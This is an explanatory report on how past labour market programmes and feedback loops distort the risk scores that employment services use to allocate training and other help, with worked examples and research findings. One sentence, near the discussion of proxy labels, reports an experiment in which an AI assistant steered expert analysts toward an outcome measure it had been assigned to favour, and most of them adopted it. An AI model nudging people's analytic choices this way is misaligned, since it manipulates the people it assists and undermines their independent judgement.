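# How past treatment distorts risk scores used to allocate employment and welfare programmes

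## What employment services predict and what they need to know

A public employment service is the government agency that registers unemployed people, helps them look for jobs and helps employers fill vacancies. In many countries it also pays unemployment benefit. Its caseworkers (some agencies call them counsellors) interview jobseekers, agree a plan with them and can refer them to a labour market programme, which is any measure meant to help unemployed people into work. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 32 European services, gives the European Union's list of these measures: training, incentives for employers to hire, sheltered and supported employment, jobs that the state creates directly, and help with starting a business. Researchers usually count job-search courses as well. WAPES, the world association of public employment services, reports in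 its summary *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026) that only 38% of the 75 countries covered offer the full range, with both income support and programmes.

Places on programmes are scarce because money and staff are limited. Members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, spend an average of 0.41% of GDP on these policies, and over a quarter of that pays for the employment service and its administration, according to the OECD's *Employment services*. Of the 32 European services that Jalvingh and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 24 named limited resources as a challenge, 23 named larger caseloads, and 20 had cut staff since 2023. Spending in constant prices had fallen more or less steadily since 2010. Meanwhile, the OECD policy brief *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026) describes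 services expanding their remit to include workers who may soon lose their jobs and people outside the labour force. In Greece, the average counsellor had 665 clients in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. A counsellor cannot give that many people close individual attention, so the service needs a way to decide who comes first.

### How a profiling model works

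Profiling means predicting a jobseeker's prospects from the records of earlier jobseekers. The older ways of sorting clients are fixed rules, such as an age limit, and the caseworker's judgement. Many services still combine these with a statistical model.

Analysts begin with a file of past clients. It contains each client's characteristics, such as age, education, work history, health and place of residence, and a recorded outcome, which is what the data show happened to the client afterwards. The agency chooses which outcome to predict. Australia, Italy and the Netherlands predict whether someone will stay unemployed for more than 12 months, the usual threshold for long-term unemployment. According to the OECD, Belgium and Sweden use six months and Denmark uses 26 weeks. Estonia predicts whether people will return to unemployment. Ireland predicts moves into employment rather than exits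 from the unemployment register, because some people leave the register when they give up looking for work.

The model then learns how the characteristics relate to the outcome. In a logistic regression, the traditional choice, each characteristic gets a weight, and the model adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Newer systems use machine-learning methods such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and can capture patterns that a single weight per characteristic would miss. When a new client registers, the agency enters the same characteristics and gets a risk score, the predicted probability of a bad recorded outcome. Some agencies instead report the chance of finding work, which carries the same information.

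The data used for prediction differ considerably between countries. VDAB, the employment service of Flanders in Belgium, runs a random forest on more than 400 characteristics. Its prototype also used jobseekers' clicks on the agency's website, but the developers dropped them because the data were too incomplete. The Dutch service cut 550 candidate items to 20 and collected all of these except age through an online questionnaire.

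These models beat chance, but not by a wide margin. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) compares three ways of labelling a third of new Flemish jobseekers as high-risk, meaning likely to be out of work for more than six months. A lottery classified 50% of people correctly, a rule that selected those with little education classified 58% correctly, and VDAB's model classified 66% correctly. The paper also cites results for American models that predict who will use up their unemployment benefit, on a scale where a lottery scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best state models scored about 0.25 and the worst below 0.1. The OECD reports that 95% of the predictions from Estonia's tool are correct, but this figure is hard to compare with the Flemish one because the two models predict different things and a high percentage is easy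 to reach when most people have the same outcome.

### Where services use it

In spring 2023, an OECD survey found that 78% of its members' employment services had profiling tools. Some of these tools only apply rules, like the Greek service's questionnaire of about 30 questions. Roughly one service in six had a tool that used artificial intelligence. The OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations for Bulgaria's employment agency, lists Flanders, Wallonia, Estonia, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal among the places where statistical profiling is established. Bulgaria is considering a new tool.

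Jalvingh and colleagues count 19 of 32 European employment services, or about 60%, as using artificial intelligence in 2025, including chatbots and software that extracts skills from job advertisements. Fewer services mention prediction or profiling in their survey answers: Flanders predicts employment, Sweden predicts job outcomes, Portugal has a profiling system, and Finland is developing a tool to assess how much support a jobseeker needs. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news item on the same survey, gives a figure of 63% for profiling or matching alone. That cannot be right if only about 60% use artificial intelligence for any purpose, so the survey's own count is safer to use.

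### One score, opposite policies

A profiling model produces a risk score, while targeting is the decision about who receives which programme. An agency can target without a prediction, but to target with one it needs a rule. It might classify everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, or above 80%, as high-risk, or it might set the threshold according to its budget. Van Landeghem and colleagues describe how Kentucky gave each benefit claimant a score from 1 to 20, with 20 for the 5% at highest risk. The state called claimants with a score of 20 to a mandatory training programme first, then those with a 19, and so on until the money ran out.

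Flanders uses its score to decide whom to contact first. VDAB sorts jobseekers into four colours by their predicted chance of finding work within six months: red below 35%, orange from 35% to 50%, yellow from 50% to 65%, and green above 65%. People in the red group and those with too little data for a score have the highest priority, and the others get attention as capacity allows. Belga's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance* reported VDAB figures showing that 56% of jobseekers fell below the 35% mark. More than half of all clients were therefore in the top-priority group, which limits how much the ranking helps decide whom to contact first. The Dutch service similarly gives jobseekers at high risk an early interview in person, while the rest use online services and see a counsellor only if they are still out of work after six months.

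Austria planned to use predicted job prospects to concentrate support on people in the middle and offer less to those with very good or very poor prospects. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, distinguish between doves, who send the people at highest risk to training, and hawks, who regard the same people as hopeless cases and withhold training in the name of efficiency.

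Both camps can use the same model and agree on everything in it. They disagree over values and over the factual question of whether the people ranked at highest risk would gain from a programme. The risk score does not measure this. The published version of *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* lists this among the drawbacks of current models, which "predict outcomes, but do not reveal which program works for whom".

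### One jobseeker, two possible outcomes

Suppose a 50-year-old warehouse clerk has just lost her job and could take a computer course. Y0 is her outcome without the course, coded 1 if she would still be unemployed a year later and 0 if she would not. Y1 is her outcome with the course, coded the same way. Statisticians call Y0 and Y1 potential outcomes. Both describe the clerk before anyone has decided whether she will take the course.

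The effect of the course on her is Y1 − Y0. Because 1 stands for long-term unemployment, a negative effect means the course helps her. If Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0, the course prevents her long-term unemployment. If both are 1, she stays out of work either way. If both are 0, she would have found a job without the course, so her place on it is wasted. The course can also harm her (Y0 = 0 and Y1 = 1), for instance if she stops applying for jobs while she attends.

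The agency will only ever see one of the two. Let D = 1 if she takes the course and D = 0 if she does not. The recorded outcome is then

Y = D × Y1 + (1 − D) × Y0,

which is Y1 for people who took the course and Y0 for people who did not. Zezulka and Genin use the same equation with one potential outcome for each programme on offer, since a real agency has more than one course to choose from. The other potential outcome never enters the file, and so nobody can read off the effect of the course on the clerk herself. What analysts can hope to estimate, under assumptions, is an average over people who share her characteristics, X. Three such quantities matter:

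- Untreated risk, P(Y0 = 1 | X), is the probability of a bad outcome for people like her if they receive no programme. They may still have a caseworker and draw benefit.
- The programme effect, E[Y1 − Y0 | X], is the average change in that outcome which the programme brings about among people like her.
- The risk score is an estimate of P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a bad recorded outcome, given whatever help people like her happened to receive.

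An ordinary profiling model produces only the risk score. When its developers report 66% accuracy, they have measured it against Y, and they would get the same figure whether past clients had taken excellent courses, useless ones or none.

### The worry, and the two questions in it

In discussing the Austrian argument that programmes do little for people with poor prospects, Zezulka and Genin object that nobody has shown that predictions of long-term unemployment can stand in for estimates of how well a programme works. They worry in particular that people labelled high-risk "may be similar to those who, historically, received ineffective programs". A high score would then reflect, at least partly, what the agency used to offer. An agency that withholds programmes from high-risk people would be refusing them help because it had helped similar people badly. The problem is less serious for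 an agency that gives high-risk people priority, but it might put them first in line for the same ineffective course.

The worry combines two separate problems. If the old programme did nothing, each participant's outcome with it (Y1) equals their outcome without it (Y0), so the recorded outcome Y also equals Y0. The score is then a sound measure of untreated risk, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that no programme could help, because the data cover only one that did not. The second problem arises if the old programme kept people out of work for longer, or if a good programme went mainly to one group and lowered that group's recorded unemployment. In either case the records no longer show what happens to people without help, and the ranking itself may be wrong.

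The score measures untreated risk if nobody with the characteristics in question took a programme, or if the programmes they took had no effect. Otherwise, whether it does depends on who received which programme and how well it worked. The same problem arises outside employment services. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, a paper on automated decisions in courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices, that an organisation's earlier decisions may have shaped the outcomes from which it now wants to learn.

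Even a score that measured untreated risk perfectly would not necessarily show who benefits most from a programme. Suppose a course would lower the risk of long-term unemployment from 70% to 68% in one group of jobseekers and from 40% to 15% in another. Ranking by untreated risk would give the places to the first group and prevent two cases per hundred places, while ranking by effect would give them to the second and prevent 25. With some other numbers the two rankings would agree, and only evidence on programmes can show which numbers are typical.

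Whether ranking by risk is appropriate depends on what the agency wants to achieve. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) formalise the aim of reaching the worst-off, using jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment as their example. Their formula counts how many of the people served have outcomes in the bad range, so the best rule is to serve people in order of predicted risk until capacity runs out. The formula counts these people whether or not the help changes anything, so it suits an agency that values attention to the worst-off in itself, or one that already knows its help works for them.

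Raji and colleagues use the example of an umbrella to show when a prediction is enough. Everyone knows that an umbrella keeps off the rain, so to decide whether to take one, a person only needs to know whether it will rain. Labour market programmes are less dependable. Zezulka and Genin summarise evaluations across OECD countries, which find that the programmes' effects are positive but small on average and differ widely between programmes and between groups of jobseekers.

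## How past programmes change the recorded outcome

A profiling model learns from the average outcomes of people who share characteristics, so any effect that past programmes had on individual clients enters the risk score through those averages.

### From one client to a group

For one person, the recorded outcome is Y = D × Y1 + (1 − D) × Y0. Rearranging gives

Y = Y0 + D × (Y1 − Y0).

A client's recorded outcome is her outcome without a programme plus, if she took one, the change it made. Now average both sides over all past clients with the same characteristics, x. The average of Y is the share of them who became long-term unemployed. Call this their recorded risk; it is the quantity that the risk score estimates. The average of Y0 is their untreated risk. That leaves D × (Y1 − Y0), which is zero for everyone who took no programme. Its average over the whole group is therefore the share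 who took part times the average change among those who took part:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y0 = 1 | x) + P(D = 1 | x) × E[Y1 − Y0 | D = 1, x]

or, in words,

recorded risk = untreated risk + share treated × average effect on those treated.

Suppose 60% of a group would become long-term unemployed without help. Half the group takes a course that lowers participants' risk by 20 percentage points. The group's recorded risk is then 60 + 0.5 × (−20) = 50%.

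The identity needs one assumption, which statisticians call consistency, that is, that a client's recorded outcome is her outcome under the option she received, whatever other people received. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, consider this reasonable in their application to child welfare hotlines, because investigating one family is unlikely to change what happens to another. The assumption is less safe in a labour market, where a trained jobseeker may take a vacancy that an untrained one would have filled. In that case, the course also affects the untrained person's recorded outcome.

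The effect in the identity is the programme's effect on the people who took it. The identity holds however caseworkers chose those people, but if they chose the clients who stood to gain most, this effect is larger than the effect for the group as a whole. There is little sign that caseworkers choose this way. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) cites evaluations from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which employment services' own assignments did no better than random ones.

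The file contains the recorded risk and the share of people treated, but many combinations of untreated risk and course effect fit those two figures, so the file alone does not reveal untreated risk. If half the group was treated, a recorded risk of 50% could come from an untreated risk of 60% and a course that cuts risk by 20 percentage points, an untreated risk of 50% and a course that has no effect, or an untreated risk of 45% and a course that raises risk by 10 points. Telling these apart takes further assumptions or an experiment, which a later section covers.

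With several programmes, each adds its own term:

recorded risk = untreated risk + the sum, over programmes, of share treated × average effect on those treated.

Each effect is the difference in risk between taking a programme and taking none. If a group's untreated risk is 60%, and 30% of the group take a course that cuts risk by 20 points while another 20% take one that raises it by 4 points, the recorded risk is 60 − 6 + 0.8 = 54.8%. If 10% take the first course and 50% take the second, the effects cancel (−2 + 2 = 0), and the recorded risk equals the untreated risk even though both courses changed participants' risk.

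Each term multiplies the share of a group that took a programme by the programme's effect on their risk, so a programme distorts the score substantially only if both are large. A course that reaches 5% of a group and cuts participants' risk by 20 percentage points lowers the group's recorded risk by one point. Average programme effects are small, so for many groups the distortion will be small. It matters most where nearly everyone in a group takes the same programme, or where a programme is unusually helpful or harmful to the group.

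Past programmes change how groups rank against each other only if they change recorded risk more for some groups than for others. *Profiling UI Claimants to Allocate Reemployment Services* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003), a report for the US Department of Labor, illustrates the general point with a thought experiment in which 0.3 is added to every claimant's predicted value. The predictions become badly wrong, but the order of claimants, and so the allocation of places, stays the same. If past programmes had lowered every group's recorded risk by the same amount, an agency that serves people in order of their scores could ignore the effect. An agency with fixed cut-offs, like the Flemish colour bands, could not, because some people would move into a different band.

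### Effective, useless and harmful programmes

When a programme is effective, its term in the identity is negative, so the recorded risk falls below the untreated risk. The gap is largest where the programme was most common and worked best. Coston and colleagues conclude more generally that a risk model fitted to recorded outcomes will underestimate untreated risk for people whom past interventions helped. In their setting, hotline workers decide which calls to investigate, and the tools predict events such as a second call about the same child. Where investigations prevent second calls, similar families will get low scores, and a worker who relies on those scores may not investigate them.

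A harmful programme raises the recorded risk above the untreated risk. People may search less for work while they attend a course (the lock-in effect), and the lost weeks can push some of them past the 12-month limit. Whether a long course appears harmful also depends on which outcome the agency records and when it measures it.

If a programme had no effect, its term is zero, so it does not inflate the score. But the group that took it can still be ranked wrongly against a group that received effective help. Suppose half of a group with an untreated risk of 60% took a useless course. Its recorded risk is still 60%. The group from the earlier example has the same untreated risk but took an effective course, so its recorded risk is 50%. The score puts the first group ten points higher, although both are equally needy. All of the error is in the second group's score, so no correction to the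 first group's score would repair the ranking.

Nor does the 60% show whether a different programme, such as a wage subsidy, would help the first group.

### Two groups with the same untreated risk

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 jobseekers, and 60% of each would become long-term unemployed without help. Caseworkers send half of A to a training course and half of B to a job search course.

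| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk | 60% | 60% |
| Programme that half of them took | Training | Job search course |
| Effect on those who took it | −20 points | +4 points |
| Recorded risk | 60 − 10 = 50% | 60 + 2 = 62% |

A profiling model with plenty of data will give A a score of 50% and B a score of 62%, even though the two groups have the same need. A's good course accounts for 10 of the 12 points between them and B's bad course for the other 2, so B ranks higher mainly because it missed out on help that worked.

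The agency now has to decide what to offer the next 100 people in group B. Its options lead to different results:

| Decision for everyone in group B | Long-term unemployment |
|---|---|
| No programme | 60% |
| The same job search course | 64% |
| Training, if it works as well for B as for A | 40% |

None of these is 62%, because the score describes a mixture of the first two. If a hawkish agency writes B off as hopeless, long-term unemployment is 60%. That is two points better than in the old records, because nobody attends the harmful course any more, and managers could easily take it as proof that B did not need the programme. They would never see that training would have kept 20 people per hundred out of long-term unemployment. If a dovish agency responds to the high score with more of the same course, long-term unemployment rises to 64%, which is worse than if it had done nothing and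 seems to confirm that B is a difficult group.

The 40% depends on an assumption that the records cannot support, because no one in B took the training. The training might have a smaller or larger effect on B than assumed.

The scores correctly forecast what will happen if everything continues as before. If A's new clients will still get training some other way, then 50% is a fair estimate for them, and an agency with extra help to offer might sensibly look at B first. But the scores mislead an agency that uses them to change who gets which programme.

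Standard accuracy tests do not detect this because they also use recorded outcomes, which predictions of 50% and 62% match perfectly. A model that correctly put both groups' untreated risk at 60% would appear to overestimate A's risk by ten points. Coston and colleagues warn that this kind of evaluation will make a valid model of untreated risk appear to perform poorly, because its predictions will not match the recorded outcomes of the people who respond to help.

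The scores also go out of date when programmes change for reasons unconnected with profiling. If a budget cut ends the training, A's long-term unemployment rises to 60%, but the model still predicts 50%. The same error appears if a neighbouring region without the training adopts the model. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) lists both changes in treatment over time and moves to a new population as reasons why predictions deteriorate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that a pilot programme in the old data may end or expand. It takes the term "zombie predictions" from Koepke and Robinson's work on American courts. New services and bail reforms there have lowered the risk of rearrest, but models trained on older cases still predict the former, higher risk.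 An employment service would have the same problem if its model predated a successful new course.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

When caseworkers act on a score, their decisions affect the outcomes that the agency later uses to check it. A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes it true, or truer. The clearest analyses of such predictions come from medicine, because doctors, like caseworkers, sometimes withhold scarce treatment from people with a poor outlook.

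van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It builds a model of six-month survival from the growth rate of tumours and reserves the treatment for patients whom the model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats those who gain little and refuses those who would have gained. The refused patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and it separates short from long survivors even better than before.

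Their proof uses the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model separates people with the outcome from people without it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start to act on it. The same model can also be harmful, which they define as some group doing worse than under the old policy.

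The same thing can happen with jobseekers. Suppose two groups of equal size have untreated risks of long-term unemployment of 60% and 40%, and a training course cuts the risk by 20 percentage points in each. When everyone takes the course, the recorded risks are 40% and 20%, and the AUC is 0.62. If the agency then withdraws training from the group with the higher score, that group's long-term unemployment rises from 40% to 60%, while the other's stays at 20%. The AUC rises to 0.71, so the model has improved by the usual measure even though more people are long-term unemployed.

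Now suppose nobody used to take the course, so the recorded risks are 60% and 40% and the AUC is 0.60. A dovish agency gives training to the high-risk group, which lowers that group's long-term unemployment to 40%. Both groups now have the same risk, so the AUC drops to 0.50, no better than guessing. Researchers describe such a model as a "victim of its own success", because it appears worthless after the agency has used it as well as it could.

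A change in accuracy after deployment therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the old policy and whom the new one helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through the possible combinations and find that both harm and benefit can occur whether AUC rises or falls. An agency that withholds help from people with poor prospects runs a greater risk of hidden harm than one that gives them priority. If everyone used to get help that works, withdrawing it from people with poor prospects always makes the prediction self-fulfilling. If the agency gives help to high-risk people, a good AUC can mask harm only when the programme makes at least some of them worse off, as B's job search course does.

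They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after an agency starts to act on its scores, then acting on them has changed nobody's chances of the outcome. In a well-calibrated model, about 60% of people with a score of 60% have the outcome. If an employment service's scores stay well calibrated year after year, that is therefore a sign that acting on them is not reducing long-term unemployment.

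These theorems cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and an old policy of treating either everyone or no one. Employment services usually start from a more complicated setting, as in groups A and B. But the simulations in the same paper produce harmful self-fulfilling models with ordinary effect sizes, and in some of them the AUC rises by more than 0.1.

### What happens when the agency retrains

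Agencies periodically refit their models to newer records. Black and colleagues found that the accuracy of Kentucky's models varied over the business cycle and recommended re-estimating them occasionally. But newer records contain the effects of decisions based on the old scores.

If the agency gives everyone in B the training and changes nothing for A, the next file will show 40% for B and 50% for A. A model retrained on this data will then rate B as lower risk than A. An agency that gives priority to high scores may therefore withdraw the training from B, even though the training lowered B's rate.

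A fixed budget widens the swing. Suppose the agency has 100 training places a year for 200 new clients, half in each group. It gives all the places to the group with the higher score and retrains its model every year on only the latest records.

| Year | Scores at the start | Who gets training | Recorded risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 50%, B 62% | B | A 60%, B 40% |
| 2 | A 60%, B 40% | A | A 40%, B 60% |
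| 3 | A 40%, B 60% | B | A 60%, B 40% |

This pattern repeats indefinitely, although each group's untreated risk stays at 60%. In this example, 100 people become long-term unemployed every year, the same number as if the places were shared equally. The harm falls on whichever group goes without places because its clients did well the year before. If training worked better for B than for A, the alternation would also waste places every second year.

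Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated retraining eventually leads either to this kind of oscillation or to a stable score. They assume that each new model fits the latest data perfectly and replaces the old one, that new clients resemble earlier ones, and that a higher score always brings more help, which lowers risk. Under these assumptions, there is exactly one score that retraining would leave unchanged, and whether retraining settles on it depends on how sharply the agency reacts to scores.

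Suppose a group has a 60% risk without training, and training lowers each person's risk by 20 percentage points. The agency trains half of the group when its score is 50%, and changes that share by 2.5 percentage points for each point the score is above or below 50%. The first score is 60%, so the agency trains 75% of the group and the recorded risk falls to 45%. With a score of 45%, it trains only 37.5% of the next clients, and the recorded risk rises to 52.5%. The following rounds give 48.75% and then about 50.6%, and the score settles at 50%. The prediction is then correct, because training half of the group lowers its risk from 60% to 50%. If the agency changed the share by more than 5 percentage points for each point of the score, every error would produce a larger error in the opposite direction, and the score would never settle. A strict cut-off, where everyone above it gets help and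 nobody below does, is the most abrupt way to respond to the score.

The stable score is still ten points below untreated risk. Liley and colleagues say that such a score predicts its own effect, and they show that it need not lead to the fewest bad outcomes for the money. They also construct a case in which an agency adopts a better-fitting method but accuracy falls because the interventions have changed in the meantime, so the agency might wrongly keep its older model. They illustrate these problems with influenza vaccination. A risk assessment leads most people to get the vaccine, a later assessment shows little influenza, and a careless reader concludes that nobody needs the vaccine any more.

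When an agency withholds help, retraining the risk model reinforces the first decision instead of reversing it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. Doctors do not offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model puts the chance at 9% for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO machines then improve, no one finds out that these patients could now survive.

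The identity limits how far such a spiral can go by itself, because withdrawing a programme that works raises the recorded risk only to the untreated risk. If the agency refuses B all help, B's recorded risk is 60% in the next file and every later one. But if no one in B ever takes the training, the data lack overlap, the condition that people with the same characteristics had some chance of receiving each option. Later analysts then cannot learn from the data whether the training would have worked.

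The problem also arises in employment programmes. A 1993 law requires American states to identify benefit claimants who are likely to use up their entitlement and refer them to job search help. Sullivan, Coffey and colleagues (2007) reviewed the results for the US Department of Labor in *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*. They point out that the score determines who is referred and that the services may change how long those people claim, which biases their recorded outcomes. They argue that anyone developing a new model has to control for the effect of the services, and they did so for most of the 28 agencies whose scores they could assess. Of the 53 agencies they surveyed, 17 had never updated their models. Those agencies' referrals could not distort their models, but only because the models relied on data from before the system existed.

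### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study these loops under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Its opening example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. The idea is much older than machine learning. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to studies of economic forecasting, including work by Morgenstern in 1928 and Merton in 1948.

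Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution of the data depend on the model in use, whereas ordinary machine learning treats it as fixed. They write D(θ) for the distribution of characteristics and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. (This D is unrelated to the D that marks whether a client took a programme.) A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from its use, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model, used in its place, would have a lower error on the data that resulted.

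The stable and optimal models can differ, as a version of their coin-toss example shows. Imagine two equally large groups, one with a 70% chance of some outcome and the other with 30%. Acting on a score above 50% raises the true chance by a fifth of the distance between the score and 50%, and acting on a score below 50% lowers it in the same way. If a model predicts 70% and 30%, acting on it changes the chances to 74% and 26%. Repeated retraining leads to the stable model, which predicts 75% and 25% and is correct. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%. These predictions are too extreme, since the actual chances become about 77% and 23%, but the average squared error is lower because the model has pushed both groups closer to certainty, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. If the outcome is long-term unemployment, nobody should want a model that gains accuracy in this way.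 "Optimal" here refers to prediction error, and neither model is guaranteed to reduce the number of people out of work.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is sufficiently well-behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without those conditions, retraining can fail to converge. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports that later work has extended the result to many other settings, but the extensions still require the model's effect on the data to be regular in some sense. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. A strict cut-off for access to training programmes violates the requirement of small changes, because a tiny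 shift in a group's score can move the whole group in or out.

Profiling is mostly a special case called outcome performativity, in which new clients' characteristics stay the same and only their outcomes change. Zezulka and Genin apply the framework to employment services by comparing the situation before and after a score guides decisions. The score affects nothing until caseworkers use it, when it starts to influence their plans and, through those plans, clients' chances of finding a job. They stress that this change is intended, since an agency would have no reason to buy a tool that didn't change its decisions.

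Changing how programmes are allocated also undermines checks that developers carry out in advance. A developer might verify that women and men with the same score face the same risk. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a score which passes this test on the training data is virtually certain to fail it once allocation decisions change. Zezulka and Genin therefore propose judging a policy by the inequality it is likely to produce once introduced.

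### Past participation as an input to the model

So far, the characteristics in x have described clients before they took any programme. Many agencies also record which programmes each client took. Most of the state files that Sullivan and colleagues received marked whether a claimant had been referred to services. Giving the model this information may not solve the problem, even though the model could then distinguish people who had help from people who did not.

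If the record includes programmes taken during the spell of unemployment that the model predicts, the model estimates two risks for each group, one for participants and one for non-participants. A new client has not taken a programme yet, so the agency enters "none" and gets the risk of past non-participants. This equals the untreated risk of the whole group if participants and non-participants were otherwise alike, a condition that several correction methods rely on.

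If the people who trained differed from those who did not, adding participation as an input can make the error larger. Suppose that half of group A were hard to place, with an untreated risk of 80%, and the other half had a risk of 40%. Caseworkers noticed the difference but did not record it, and they sent the hard-to-place half to training, which cut their risk to 60%. As before, the average untreated risk is 60%, half the group trained, training cut their risk by 20 points, and the recorded risk is 50%. But a model that includes participation now predicts a risk of 60% for people who trained and 40% for people who did not, so training appears to raise risk by 20 points even though it lowered it by that amount. For a new client with "none" in the participation field, the model predicts 40%, which is 20 points below the group's average untreated risk. The score without participation was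 50%, only 10 points too low. Statisticians call this problem unmeasured confounding, because an unrecorded factor influenced both who got the programme and how they fared.

Programme participation during an earlier spell of unemployment is different, because the agency knows about it when the client registers. The identity still applies, with past participation as one more characteristic in x. But "untreated" now means without another programme, and the baseline already includes any lasting effect of the earlier one. The model's weight on past participation reflects both that lasting effect and the reasons why caseworkers chose these people for the programme. Someone for whom a course worked well may never register again, so people whom it failed will be overrepresented among returning clients who have taken it. A high score for these clients is still usable as a forecast, but it is misleading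 as a guide to whether the course works. Under a hawkish rule, a client could also lose access to help because a caseworker once sent her on a useless course.

Past programmes can affect a risk score through other inputs even when the model leaves out participation. The version that Black and colleagues preferred for Kentucky has 15 inputs and no record of programmes taken. Its inputs include earlier benefit claims, whether the claimant used up an earlier entitlement, receipt of welfare and food stamps, and eligibility for a federal training scheme. A course taken five years ago would have shortened or lengthened someone's claims history, depending on how good it was. This indirect effect on scores was probably weak in Kentucky, because adding only measures of past claims to the basic model did not improve its predictions.

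Programmes can also change an input while the model is in use. Liley and colleagues imagine a score that is correctly higher for patients on a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors who see the score take patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients are admitted. If an analyst then fits a new model to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is. A profiling model could go wrong in the same way over computer skills. If poor computer skills raise the score and caseworkers respond with an effective course, the data used to fit the next model will show jobseekers who registered with poor skills doing nearly as well as everyone else. If the agency cancelled the course because of this, the old disadvantage would return.

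## When the recorded outcome is a poor measure of need

The examples of groups A and B assumed that the records correctly show who is still out of work, but real records are less reliable. An employment service wants to know who will struggle to find a job, but it only has registration dates, benefit payments and, in some countries, job records. If it trains its model on any of these, it is using a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for what the service cares about. Where the label differs from actual need, a risk score can be wrong about need even if no past client took part in a programme.

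### Whom each label misclassifies

American states predict whether a claimant will use up her benefit entitlement. Someone with 26 weeks of benefit who starts work in week 27 therefore counts as a failure, while someone who gives up looking for work and stops claiming in week 20 counts as a success. Two people with the same job prospects can also have different recorded outcomes because one has a shorter entitlement.

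German law instead defines long-term unemployment as more than a year of continuous unemployment (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*). Time on a programme does not interrupt a spell, nor does sickness or another break of up to six weeks. In the paper's 2% sample of German records from 2010 to 2016, 97,599 of 643,690 spells (15.2%) lasted more than a year. The other spells did not all end in a job, because some people stop dealing with the employment service. A jobseeker who gives up after ten months is therefore recorded as a success, as is someone who is out of work for ten months, works for two and is then out of work for another ten.

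Ireland's model predicts moves into employment, so it doesn't count people who stop looking for work as successes. Austria's planned model was stricter and counted only months in unsubsidised work. Under that rule, someone on a wage subsidy counts as a failure, even if the employer later keeps her on. These measures also depend on which jobs the records cover. The German files omit self-employed people and civil servants, so a jobseeker who opened a shop would appear not to have found work.

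| Recorded failure | People who look worse off than they are | People who look better off than they are |
|---|---|---|
| Using up benefit | Those who start work just after the last payment | Those who stop claiming without a job |
| More than 12 months unemployed | Those finishing a long course that will lead to a job | Those who leave the register without a job |
| Too few months in unsubsidised work | The self-employed, if job records omit them, and people whose subsidised job will become permanent | Those whose job ends soon after the agency stops counting |

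*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) predicts the length of German unemployment spells in days, up to 24 months. This separates a spell of 13 months from one of 23, which would get the same label under a 12-month cutoff. But even with this finer measure, if people leave the register without a job, their recorded spells are too short.

Which mistakes matter depends on the purpose. Benefit exhaustion is close to what an agency needs to predict if it wants to forecast benefit spending, but it is a rough proxy if the agency wants to reach people with poor prospects. Van Landeghem and colleagues therefore argue that policymakers cannot simply pick an outcome at the start and leave the rest to analysts. Analysts may not examine the choice closely either. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which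 expert analysts worked with an AI assistant. The experimenters randomly assigned the assistant an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure.

### Courses that outlast the outcome window

Every label has an outcome window, the period over which the agency observes what happens to a client. Suppose success means at least three months of unsubsidised work within seven months of registering. If a jobseeker starts a six-month course on the day she registers, only one month remains when it ends, so the agency records a failure even if she starts a permanent job the next day. She could succeed only by quitting the course early. For someone who completes a course to count as a success, it can last at most four months if it starts on the day of registration, and at most two if it starts two months later.

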